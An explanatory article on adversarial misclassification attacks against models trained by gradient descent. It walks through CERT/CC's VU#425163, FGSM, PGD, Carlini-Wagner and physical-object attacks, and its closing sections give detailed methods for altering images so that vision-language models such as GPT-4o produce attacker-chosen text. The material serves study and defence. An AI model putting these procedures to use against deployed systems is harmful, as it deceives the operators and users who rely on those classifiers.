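# Misclassification attacks on models trained by gradient descent, and the harm they do to confidentiality, integrity and availability

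## What is a misclassification attack on a model trained by gradient descent?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a mail filter labels a message as spam or legitimate, and a face recognition system labels a photograph with a name. In a misclassification attack, someone supplies or alters an input so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers also call this evasion, and they call the input an adversarial example. Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which are usually trained by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that lowers its error. In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notes on security flaws, issued note VU#425163 on models trained this way. In it, CERT/CC treats their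 openness to misclassification attacks as a vulnerability in the algorithm itself, regardless of which product uses it.

### A small mail filter, trained and then fooled

Consider a mail filter that looks at only two things: how often a message contains the word "prize" and how often it contains "meeting". Those two counts, written as a list, are the message's feature vector, x. The label, y, is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The filter multiplies each count by a weight, adds a constant b, and so arrives at a score:

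g(x) = w₁ × (count of "prize") + w₂ × (count of "meeting") + b

The filter labels a message "spam" if its score is above zero and "legitimate" otherwise. The two weights and the constant are the model's parameters. Messages that score exactly zero lie on the decision boundary, which for this filter is a straight line on a chart with one word count along each axis.

Training has to find good values for the parameters. In this example, all three start at zero, and the model is trained on one message known to be spam, which contains "prize" twice and does not contain "meeting". The message's score is 0, which the standard conversion, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), turns into a spam probability of 0.5. The loss measures how wrong this output is. A common choice, cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, here about 0.69. The gradient lists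 the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, which is −1 for w₁, 0 for w₂ and −0.5 for b. One step of gradient descent moves each parameter against its slope. With a step size of 0.5, w₁ rises to 0.5, w₂ stays at zero and b rises to 0.25. The same message now scores 1.25, its spam probability is 0.78, and the loss has dropped to about 0.25. Real training repeats this step over thousands of messages, usually on a small random batch at a time, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

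Suppose training ends with w₁ = 1.5, w₂ = −1 and b = −0.5. The spam message scores 2.5 and goes to the junk folder. The spammer then adds "meeting" three times at the bottom. The score falls to −0.5 and the message reaches the inbox, although any person reading it would still see an advertisement for a prize. The spammer has changed the message while the parameters stayed fixed, which is the reverse of what happens in training. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) points out that for a linear filter, the slope of the score with respect to each word count is that word's weight. A spammer who can read the weights therefore knows which word to add.

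### Targeted attacks, poisoning and ordinary bugs

With only two labels, a message can be misclassified in only one way. If the mail service sorts messages into an inbox, a promotions folder and a junk folder, the spammer can choose between an untargeted and a targeted attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the message gets any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack seeks a particular wrong label, such as "inbox". Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use the terms this way in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but older work often uses them differently. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, uses "targeted" for an attack on a specific set of samples, for instance to harm one particular user, and "specific" for the error sought by an attacker who wants a particular wrong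 label. Readers can therefore easily mistake two descriptions of the same experiment for descriptions of different experiments.

Misclassification attacks do not interfere with training, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters, so the trained model is already damaged. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to trigger the error. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs.

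The vocabulary has shifted here too. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed attacks on spam filters that learn word statistics and used "poisoning" for both activities. His "type I" attack adds words to a spam message to get it delivered, which is now called evasion. His "type II" attack corrupts the filter's word statistics so that innocent mail starts to look like spam. He describes a 2004 example of type II in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd put common English words into spam messages, then used those messages for training and testing. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

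Machine learning software also has ordinary bugs. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a buffer overflow, a memory-handling mistake, in the TensorFlow library. A programmer can find and patch the faulty lines, and existing security practice handles this well. The mail filter above has no faulty line to patch, because it adds up the score exactly as its designer intended, but the spam still gets through. The paper, three of whose authors also worked on the CERT/CC note, places this kind of flaw at the level of the algorithm, like the weaknesses that cryptographers found in the DES cipher and the MD5 hash function. Every product that uses a weak algorithm has the weakness, however carefully its programmers wrote the code.

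### What the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change

An attacker with full access can load the model into their own environment, inspect its parameters and compute gradients. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be labels alone or may include the model's confidence in each label. Much of the literature calls these settings "white-box" and "black-box", but Spring and colleagues prefer "full access" and "query access" because those terms describe the access directly. Many real attackers have a level of access between the two. For example, they may know the type of model but not its parameters.

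Graham-Cumming showed in 2004 how much query access can help an attacker. He first added random words to a spam message without any feedback, and only 0.04% of the modified messages got past the filter. He then embedded a remote image in each message so that he could tell whether the message had arrived, and used this feedback to train a second filter. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message past the original filter. He did this without access to that filter's parameters. He judged the attack impractical, and disabling remote images prevents it.

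Biggio and Roli object to the claim that some black-box attacks need no knowledge of the classifier, because the attacker at least knows what task it performs and must have some idea which features it uses. Their example is a malware detector that monitors what a program does when it runs. Adding code that never executes will not change the detector's classification of the program, and an attacker who does not know what the detector monitors could waste many queries finding this out.

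The remaining assumption is the perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker is assumed to make to the input under a stated measure of distance. In the mail filter, the natural measure is the number of added words. The attack fails with a budget of two, because the spam message still scores 0.5, but works with a budget of three. A claim that a classifier resists attack therefore means little without both the budget and the distance measure.

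The sensible way to measure distance depends on the application. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files from counts of certain keywords in each file's structure. Removing parts of a PDF tends to corrupt it, while adding parts is easy, so they only added keywords and measured the budget by the number added. With each detector set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, malicious files almost always evaded a linear detector after as few as 5 to 10 additions. With images, researchers more often limit the change in pixel values so that a person would still name the object correctly.

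Small budgets are partly a mathematical convenience. Spring and colleagues grant that they make the problem tractable and help researchers understand how models behave, but doubt that they describe real intruders. Computer permissions tend to be all or nothing, and somebody who can write to a file can usually rewrite all of it. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) had earlier avoided a fixed budget by assigning a penalty to each change. Their attacker alters a message only while the total penalty stays below the gain from getting it through. A spammer, for example, will not garble an advertisement so badly that it no longer sells anything. This seems the more natural assumption for spam, though a limit on visible change is also reasonable for a photograph that has to get past a human guard.

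### The component, the system and the security triad

The trained model is one component of a system, the product or service that collects the inputs and acts on the labels. For the mail filter, the system also includes the server that receives the message, the code that counts the words and the rule that moves spam to the junk folder. Spring and colleagues add sensors, data processing and monitoring tools to the list, and each of these can have its own weaknesses.

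The distinction matters because the harm from a wrong label depends on how the label is used. If the filter misses an advertisement, the reader loses a few seconds, but if the filter is the only check on attachments, the same kind of error can let in malware. A change in the surroundings can also create a vulnerability. Spring and his co-authors observe that nobody had reason to worry about stickers on stop signs until cars began to read the signs.

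Security specialists usually classify harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those allowed to have it. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters data or behaviour. Availability means that people can use the service when they need it. Biggio and Roli classify evasion as an attack on integrity, as do Vassilev and colleagues. This fits the model well enough, but the harm to the surrounding system may be to confidentiality or availability instead.

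### From spam filters to neural networks

Misclassification attacks are older than the current generation of neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues mention theoretical work from 1988, but Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game and worked out which changes would disguise a given message with the least effort. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which learns by counting words and doesn't use gradient descent, and they assumed the attacker knew everything about it. A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped that assumption and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to construct the inputs. Biggio and colleagues did so in a paper on PDF malware that covers small neural networks as well as other classifiers. *Intriguing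 properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy and colleagues, gave adversarial examples their name and showed them for deep networks that classify images. The same altered image could also fool a second network trained on different data, so the error was not specific to one training run. That result drew wide attention from 2014 onwards, and Biggio and Roli complain, with some justification, that many later authors took 2014 for the field's beginning.

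### What VU#425163 claims

According to CERT/CC's vulnerability note VU#425163, an attacker who can influence the items to be classified can force "arbitrary misclassifications" from a model trained using gradient descent. Allen Householder, Jonathan Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright describe the flaw in both words and symbols in the note, which was published on 19 March 2020 and last revised on 4 June 2020.

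The formal version starts from ordinary training. Let f(θ, x) be the output of a neural network with parameters θ for the feature vector x, and let L be the loss. The ideal parameters θ⋆ are those with the lowest expected loss over all pairs of inputs and correct labels:

θ⋆ = arg min over θ of E( L( f(θ, x), y ) )

For a neural network, finding θ⋆ exactly is often beyond any practical amount of computing. Stochastic gradient descent supplies a good-enough substitute, θ̂, and f(θ̂, ·) is the fitted network that goes into use. The authors then claim that, given an input x to which the fitted network assigns the label y, it is possible to find another input x′ such that

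- the difference between x and x′ is smaller than some arbitrary ε, and
- the fitted network gives x′ an arbitrarily different label y′.

This describes a targeted attack within a perturbation budget. As worded, it covers every neural network fitted by stochastic gradient descent and any wrong label the attacker might want, but the paper contains no proof of anything so general. The paper does exclude other attacks on machine learning and models trained by other methods.

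The authors say it is not always clear what kind or amount of interaction an attacker needs. Some attacks work with only minor or indirect contact, though more access generally makes the job easier. An attacker who has information about any part of the process, whether the training data, the training results, the model or the data it processes in operation, can with "sufficient effort" craft an input that yields a label of their choosing. In the cases the authors knew of, that effort ranged from seconds to weeks of computing time on commodity hardware. They do not break this range down by type of model or level of access, so it gives little help in estimating the effort needed to attack a particular product.

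They illustrate the flaw with three cases:

- **Automatic speech recognition.** An attacker who can choose the audio clip can also choose the text that the system transcribes from it.
- **Face recognition.** An attacker can make the system report a chosen identity across many photographs and in different lighting, either by wearing specially made eyeglass frames or by manipulating the source photo.
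- **Tesla Autopilot.** In March 2019 researchers showed on a closed course that stickers on the road surface could make the car change lanes. In January 2020 others demonstrated similar attacks with projected images, which a drone could supply.

According to CERT/CC, the impact of a misclassification attack depends on the model's purpose and the systems it is part of. The result might be a false transcript, a mistaken identity or a car in the wrong lane. CERT/CC adds that vendors tend not to disclose which machine learning algorithms they use, so a customer may be unable to tell whether its note applies to a product. The note names no vendor and leaves the severity fields blank. It recommends adversarial training and layered defences, but CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution.

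## How does an attacker compute an input that gets the label they want?

Training a model involves calculating how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. An attacker with full access to the model can do the same calculation for each feature of the input, then alter the input to lower the loss for the label they want. The methods below all build on this calculation and differ mainly in how they limit the change to the input and how many steps they take. Attackers without full access need other methods or a substitute model of their own.

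### One loss, two gradients

A single step of training changes the parameters θ:

θ ← θ − η ∇θ L( f(θ, x), y )

Here ∇θ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and η is the step size. A single step of a targeted attack changes the input x:

x ← x − η ∇x L( f(θ, x), t )

The slopes are now taken with respect to the features of x, while θ stays fixed, and the label t that the attacker wants replaces the correct label y. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, can produce either set of slopes, so the attack needs very little code that a machine learning engineer doesn't already have.

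In the mail filter, the spam message's score of 2.5 corresponds to a spam probability of 0.92. With "legitimate" as the target, the slope of the loss for each word is that probability times the word's weight, or about 1.4 for "prize" and −0.9 for "meeting". Adding "meeting" worked because its slope is negative.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both calculations into one expression:

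min over θ of E( max over δ in S of L( f(θ, x + δ), y ) )

S is the set of changes that the perturbation budget allows. The inner maximum over δ is an untargeted attack, which searches for the allowed change that most increases the model's loss on the correct label. The outer part is training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low even after the attack. Ordinary training omits the inner part, so it does not directly train the model to label altered inputs correctly.

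### Why small changes add up: a linear example

Suppose a linear classifier decides whether a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels shows a dog. Its 10,000 features are the pixel values, which range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. A photograph of something else scores −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12 that it shows a dog.

The attacker adds 0.02 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.02 from every pixel with a negative weight. This is about 5 steps on the usual 0–255 grey scale. (This assumes no pixel is so close to black or white that the change would take it out of range.) Each pixel raises the score by 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and 10,000 of them together raise it by 4. The photograph now scores +2, and the probability of "dog" is 0.88.

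Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they largely cancel out. The score typically changes by only 0.0004 × √10,000 = 0.04, and the probability of "dog" still rounds to 0.12.

The attacker's change is thus 100 times as effective as typical noise that alters each pixel by the same amount. The effects of n coordinated changes add up in proportion to n, while those of n random changes add up in proportion to √n, so the ratio between them is √n, here 100. This is the largest possible ratio, and it requires weights of equal size. In general, the ratio is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It shrinks as a few large weights come to dominate, and it falls to 1 if only one weight is nonzero.

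This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). In the paper's notation, changing each of n features by ε raises the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Goodfellow et al. tested this on a linear classifier, trained by logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a much larger change than in the dog example, but nearly all the pixels in these images are black or white, and people can still read the digits.

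### Following the slope of the score

A linear classifier has the same slopes everywhere, so the attacker only has to compute them once. In a neural network the slopes change as the input changes. Biggio and colleagues dealt with this in 2013 by taking many small steps and computing the slopes again after each one. They stated the attacker's problem as

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

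where x₀ is the original malicious input, g is the classifier's score (above zero for "malicious"), d is the distance measure and d_max is the perturbation budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start at x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of g at the current input and scale it to length 1.
3. Take a step of fixed size in the opposite direction.
4. If the result is further than d_max from x₀, move it back to the boundary of the allowed region.
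5. Repeat until the score stops falling appreciably.

With two labels, the attacker always wants "legitimate", which the model assigns to any input that scores below zero. Biggio and colleagues kept lowering the score for as long as the budget allowed, because a defender could catch an input that scored just below zero by adjusting the threshold slightly.

Against a linear detector of malicious PDF files, the attack added the keyword whose weight lowered the score most, usually "/Linearized", until that keyword's count reached its cap, and then moved on to the next keyword. Neural networks resisted the same attack much better, probably because their gradient is tiny when they score a file as almost certainly malicious. In a network with one hidden layer and an output g between 0 and 1, every component of the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), which is about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999. A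 step in any direction then barely lowers the score, and the search stops after making almost no progress.

To get past these flat regions, Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the quantity being minimised:

g(x) − (λ/n) × Σ k( (x − xᵢ)/h )

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ. The function k shrinks as x moves away from a sample, h sets how quickly it shrinks, and λ sets how much the term counts. This "mimicry" term pulls the attack towards inputs that look like legitimate ones, even where g is flat. It greatly helped attacks on neural networks but hindered those on linear detectors, because the detour used up more of the budget.

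The attack also worked on an image. It altered a 3 so that a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s labelled it a 7. The altered image looked like a mixture of the two digits when the attack included the mimicry term, but only weakly resembled a 7 when it didn't. A classifier's score can apparently fall a long way without the input looking much more like the target to a person.

### One step, then many

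Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a much quicker attack, the fast gradient sign method. It treats the network as if it were linear near the input and applies the rule from the dog example: change every feature by the full budget ε, in whichever direction helps. The original version is untargeted and raises the loss for the correct label y:

x′ = x + ε sign( ∇x L( f(θ, x), y ) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope and discards its size. To aim at a chosen label t, the attacker lowers the loss for that label, so the plus becomes a minus:

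x′ = x − ε sign( ∇x L( f(θ, x), t ) )

With ε = 0.25, the untargeted version caused a maxout network, a type of neural network, to misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. With ε = 0.1, it caused a related network to misclassify 87.15% of altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

A single step relies on slopes measured at the starting point, which can be misleading further along. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces between an ordinary input and its altered version. The direction chosen by the fast gradient sign method crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues'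 explanation, that the network is linear around the input.

That conclusion may be too strong. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the target label's score along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because the score can change roughly linearly overall even when the path crosses many short pieces. In practice, an attacker benefits from measuring the slopes again along the way.

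Projected gradient descent does this. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) describes it as the fast gradient sign method run repeatedly with a smaller step, with a random starting point and a correction that keeps the input within the budget. In its targeted form, each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α sign( ∇x L( f(θ, xₖ), t ) ) )

where α is the step size and Π is the correction, called a projection. The attacker

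1. picks a random starting point within the budget around the original input;
2. computes the slopes of the loss for label t at the current point;
3. moves each feature by α in the direction that lowers this loss;
4. returns any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4, and tries another starting point if the label is still not t.

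For example, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.53 after three steps if every step pushes it up. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. If the pixel's slope changes sign along the way, later steps can move it back down, which is impossible with a single step.

A search like this could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues checked how often that happens by running the untargeted version from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, far apart from one another, but the final loss was nearly the same every time, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that an input with a much higher loss might exist somewhere that gradient methods rarely reach. That possibility matters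 less to an attacker, who can use any input that gets the label they want, than to a defender, who would like to know that no such input exists.

### Searching for the smallest change

Projected gradient descent fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging input within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round by fixing the label and looking for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the label of x + δ being t

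The condition on the label is hard to handle with gradients, because a label either changes or does not and so has no useful slope. They replaced it with a function that falls smoothly as the input gets closer to the target label:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c × f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max{ Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t } − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The Z values are the network's logits, its raw scores for each label before it converts them into probabilities. The function f, which is different from the network f(θ, x) above, measures how far the target label's logit is below the highest other logit. Suppose a mail service gives a message logits of 5 for junk, 3 for promotions and 1 for inbox, and the target is "inbox". The function equals 5 − 1 = 4, and it reaches zero when the logit for "inbox" equals the highest other logit. The constant κ sets how far above the other logits the target's logit must rise before the function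 stops falling. With κ = 2, the function keeps falling until "inbox" leads by 2, which gives a more confident error.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible functions. The best required about a third as much change to the image as the worst, the cross-entropy loss, which earlier work had usually recommended. Cross-entropy has a problem similar to the flat regions that Biggio and colleagues had found. Its slope near an unaltered image was about a millionth of its slope near the adversarial one. No single value of c works in both places, because if c is large enough to start the search, the size of the change has almost no effect later. Functions that use logits largely avoid this problem.

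The search changes the image too little to get the label if c is too small, and more than necessary if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c by binary search and kept the smallest that worked. For each value, they ran up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a faster variant of gradient descent.

Carlini and Wagner also had to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. They wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in this range, and searched over w, so they didn't need a projection.

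The method above measures the change as ordinary straight-line distance. An attacker can instead minimise the largest change to any one pixel, but penalising only that change leaves the search swinging back and forth between two pixels. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time the attack kept every change below it.

They then used Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, to compare this version with the two sign-based attacks. The test used 1,000 images that the network had labelled correctly. The table gives the success rate, followed in brackets by the largest pixel change, averaged over the successful attacks.

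| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign (many steps) | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

All three attacks could make the network misclassify with a change of about one grey level out of 255, but only the attacks with many steps could reliably make it give the label the attacker chose. The one-step attack failed because its single direction didn't lead to the target label, not because the change was too small, since the comparison set no upper limit on its size. An evaluation that tries only the one-step attack could therefore make a network look almost immune to targeted attacks when it has hardly any resistance to them.

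These figures are from 2016 and describe a network with no defences, but they show that computing time was no obstacle even then, since none of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a software library that includes ready-made code for the Carlini-Wagner attack in targeted and untargeted forms. For the untargeted form, the library reverses the comparison, so the search ends when any other label scores higher than the correct one.

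### Objects that fool a classifier from many angles

So far the attacker has controlled the exact numbers that enter the model. With a physical object, a camera produces those numbers, and they change with the angle, distance and lighting. Adversarial images made by the methods above often stop working after even a slight rotation.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by including the camera in the calculation. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for one input that works on average over many possible views. If v is a random view, drawn from a range that the attacker chooses, the problem is

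maximise over x′: E( log P( t | v(x′) ) − λ × ‖ LAB(v(x′)) − LAB(v(x)) ‖ )

The first part is the log-probability that the classifier gives to the target label for x′ in that view. The second part penalises visible differences from the original, measured in LAB, a colour space where distance roughly matches the difference a person perceives. Averaging over every possible view is impossible, so at each step the method draws a fresh sample of views, averages their gradients and uses the result to update x′.

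For a solid object, x′ is the pattern of colour on its surface, and v is a program that renders the object from a given position. Once the position and lighting are fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of the colours at points on the surface, plus a constant. This makes it easy to compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to those colours.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method in three stages, always against Inception v3 and with target labels picked at random:

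- **Flat images.** They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation (up to 22.5 degrees either way), scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time.
- **Simulated objects.** They made 200 patterns, 20 for each of ten computer models such as a dog, a sofa and a taxi, and rendered each from 100 random positions. The average was 83.4%, but the results varied widely and some patterns did much worse.
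- **Printed objects.** They 3D-printed a turtle with "rifle" as its target and a baseball with "espresso" as its target, then photographed each 100 times while moving around it.

In 100 photographs of the turtle, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave it another wrong label 16 times and labelled it a turtle twice. In 100 photographs of the baseball, it chose espresso 59 times, another wrong label 31 times and baseball 10 times. It had correctly labelled copies of both objects with ordinary colouring every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target label, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

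The first two stages drew their test views from the same range that the attack had prepared for, so their high rates are not very surprising. The printed objects are a harder test because real light and ink differ from any simulation. The printer reproduced colours so poorly that the researchers had to add random colour errors to the range of views. Two objects are a small sample, though, and the researchers chose the camera positions by hand. The method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range. Widening that range generally requires a larger change to the surface, and some of the altered surfaces were noticeably odd. The attack also needed full access to the classifier.

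### From one label to a whole sentence

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written prompt and replies in text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Choosing each token is in effect a classification, with the model's entire vocabulary as the labels. An attacker who wants a particular reply therefore has to make a targeted attack succeed on every token with a single altered picture.

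Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, showed how to do this. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(reply) = P(t₁ | prompt, picture) × P(t₂ | prompt, picture, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, picture, t₁, t₂) × …

The attack changes the picture, within the budget, to make the product of the target tokens' probabilities as large as possible. Every token depends on the same pixels, so a change that makes the third token more likely may make the seventh less likely. Longer replies are also harder to produce, because even if each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token reply has a probability of only about 0.35.

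Wang and colleagues first tried projected gradient descent on a model called LLaVA and could not get the replies they wanted. They made two changes. They replaced the plain steps with Adam, which smooths the gradient over successive steps. They also replaced the projection with a formula that keeps each pixel within the budget automatically:

x′ = x_low + σ(z) × (x_high − x_low)

Here x_low and x_high are the lowest and highest values that the budget allows for the pixel, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the attacker searches over z. This is essentially Carlini and Wagner's method with a narrower range, because ½(tanh(w) + 1) equals σ(2w). On the model Phi3, the success rate was 71% with neither the formula nor Adam's smoothing, 79% with the formula alone, 88% with the smoothing alone and 96% with both. The average number of steps fell from 104 to 26.

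The main experiment covered LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL, four open models to which the researchers had full access. They changed each pixel by at most 4, 8 or 16 grey levels out of 255. They combined 5 prompts, 10 pictures and 10 target replies. In one case, the prompt asked for a description of the picture and the model replied with the full name of the NeurIPS conference. Success rates ranged from 78% to 100%, depending on the model and the prompt.

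Wang and colleagues break these results down by prompt rather than by budget, but they give rates by budget for a simpler task, in which the altered picture had to make the model deny that a plainly visible object was present. Without an attack, the four models made this mistake on 0.3% to 6.7% of 518 pictures. With a budget of 4 levels, the rate was at least 98.9% for every model, and larger budgets made little difference. This task only requires a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, so these rates are weak evidence of how large a budget an attacker needs to make a model produce a chosen sentence.

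The exact figures for chosen replies warrant some caution. The paper gives their average as 90.25%, but the individual rates average 90.75%. The rates for Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL are also identical for four of the five prompts, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Another model, GPT-4o, judged success by whether the target text had manipulated the reply, which is a looser test than whether the reply matched the target word for word.

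Wang and colleagues also claim to be the first to show such precise control, yet they cite a 2023 paper by Bailey and colleagues on pictures that make a model output specific strings. The general finding would hold even if they weren't first and the table had small errors. It is less certain how widely the attack would work in practice. Wang and colleagues report that their altered pictures transfer poorly to models with a different architecture, and that the attack gets harder as the target reply gets longer.

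## What can an attacker do without seeing inside the model?

An attacker with only query access cannot compute the model's gradients. They can still craft an input that fools a different model that does the same job, then submit that input to the target. They can also send the target many inputs and work out from its answers which changes bring an input closer to being misclassified. As far as anyone has documented, real attackers mostly use simpler methods.

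### Attacking a substitute

The second spam filter that Graham-Cumming trained in 2004 was an early example of a substitute, a model the attacker can inspect that stands in for one they can't. The modern version of the attack comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016). It assumes that the attacker has no large training set and sees only the labels that the victim, the model under attack, gives to chosen inputs. The attacker

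1. collects a few typical inputs, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit;
2. submits them to the victim and records the labels;
3. trains a substitute network on the labelled inputs;
4. makes a new input from each old one by moving every feature a small distance λ in the direction that raises the substitute's output for the victim's label;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 several times with the enlarged collection;
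6. attacks the finished substitute with the full-access methods already described, and submits the results to the victim.

Step 4 produces inputs in directions where the substitute's output changes, because the victim's labels are most informative there. Papernot and his co-authors also tried random noise inputs, but substitutes trained on them learned nothing useful. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 starting inputs become 6,400 after six rounds.

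Researchers tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and the service trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could not see its internals. One substitute model started from 150 images in a standard test set and reached 81% accuracy. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad and reached 67%. With a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples from the first substitute and 78.72% of those from the second.

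A substitute evidently doesn't have to be very good at the task. In a similar test on traffic signs, the least accurate of three substitutes produced examples that transferred at least as well as the others'. The substitute's design seems to matter more than Papernot and colleagues suggest. They say its effect is limited, but the share of examples that transferred ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs.

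These were untargeted attacks with a large budget. As the budget grew, the MetaMind model labelled most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s, regardless of the original digit. An attacker who needed a 3 to be read as a 5 would presumably have succeeded much less often.

An attacker can make far fewer queries by extending only a random sample of the collection in later rounds. Starting from 100 inputs, three rounds of doubling followed by three rounds of 100 new inputs would take 1,100 queries, while doubling in all six rounds would take 6,400. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used a sampling method of this kind in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. With a logistic regression, a very simple model, as the substitute, they needed only 800 queries to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified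 88.94%.

The same paper measured transfer between different kinds of digit classifier. A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, misclassified 87.42% of the examples made for a logistic regression. Neural networks were the most resistant, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made for. A majority vote among five kinds of model still misclassified up to 44.14% of the examples.

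### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Training a substitute for a model as large as GPT-4o would take a huge amount of work, but an attacker can use an existing model instead. Each model in the freely available CLIP family has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP is trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. An attacker can therefore pick a caption and alter an unrelated picture until its embedding resembles the caption's. If the target model interprets pictures in a similar way, it will describe the altered picture as showing what is in the caption.

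Huang, Luo and colleagues, in *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, report a 96% success rate on GPT-4o with this approach. They gave each photograph a randomly chosen caption as its target, and had an image generator draw the caption. At each of 300 steps, they used three CLIP models to compute one gradient that moves the photograph towards the drawing, g_I, and another that moves it towards the caption, g_T. They then combined the two:

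g = 0.7 g_I + 0.3 g_T

The drawing contains details that the caption does not mention, such as the breed of a dog, and matching these can move the photograph away from the caption. The gradients opposed each other for 15.5% of the photographs at the first step and 83.5% at the last. When they did, the researchers removed the part of g_I that opposed g_T. For example, if g_T is (1, 0) and g_I is (−2, 3), g_I becomes (0, 3).

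The attack changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255 and did not query the victim models while making the pictures. It succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4o and 86% on Gemini 2.0. An older method that relied on a single CLIP model never exceeded 6% on either. The best earlier method, M-Attack, reached 82% on GPT-4o in this comparison, although *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced it, had reported over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Success rates depend on the choice of pictures and targets as well as on the attack.

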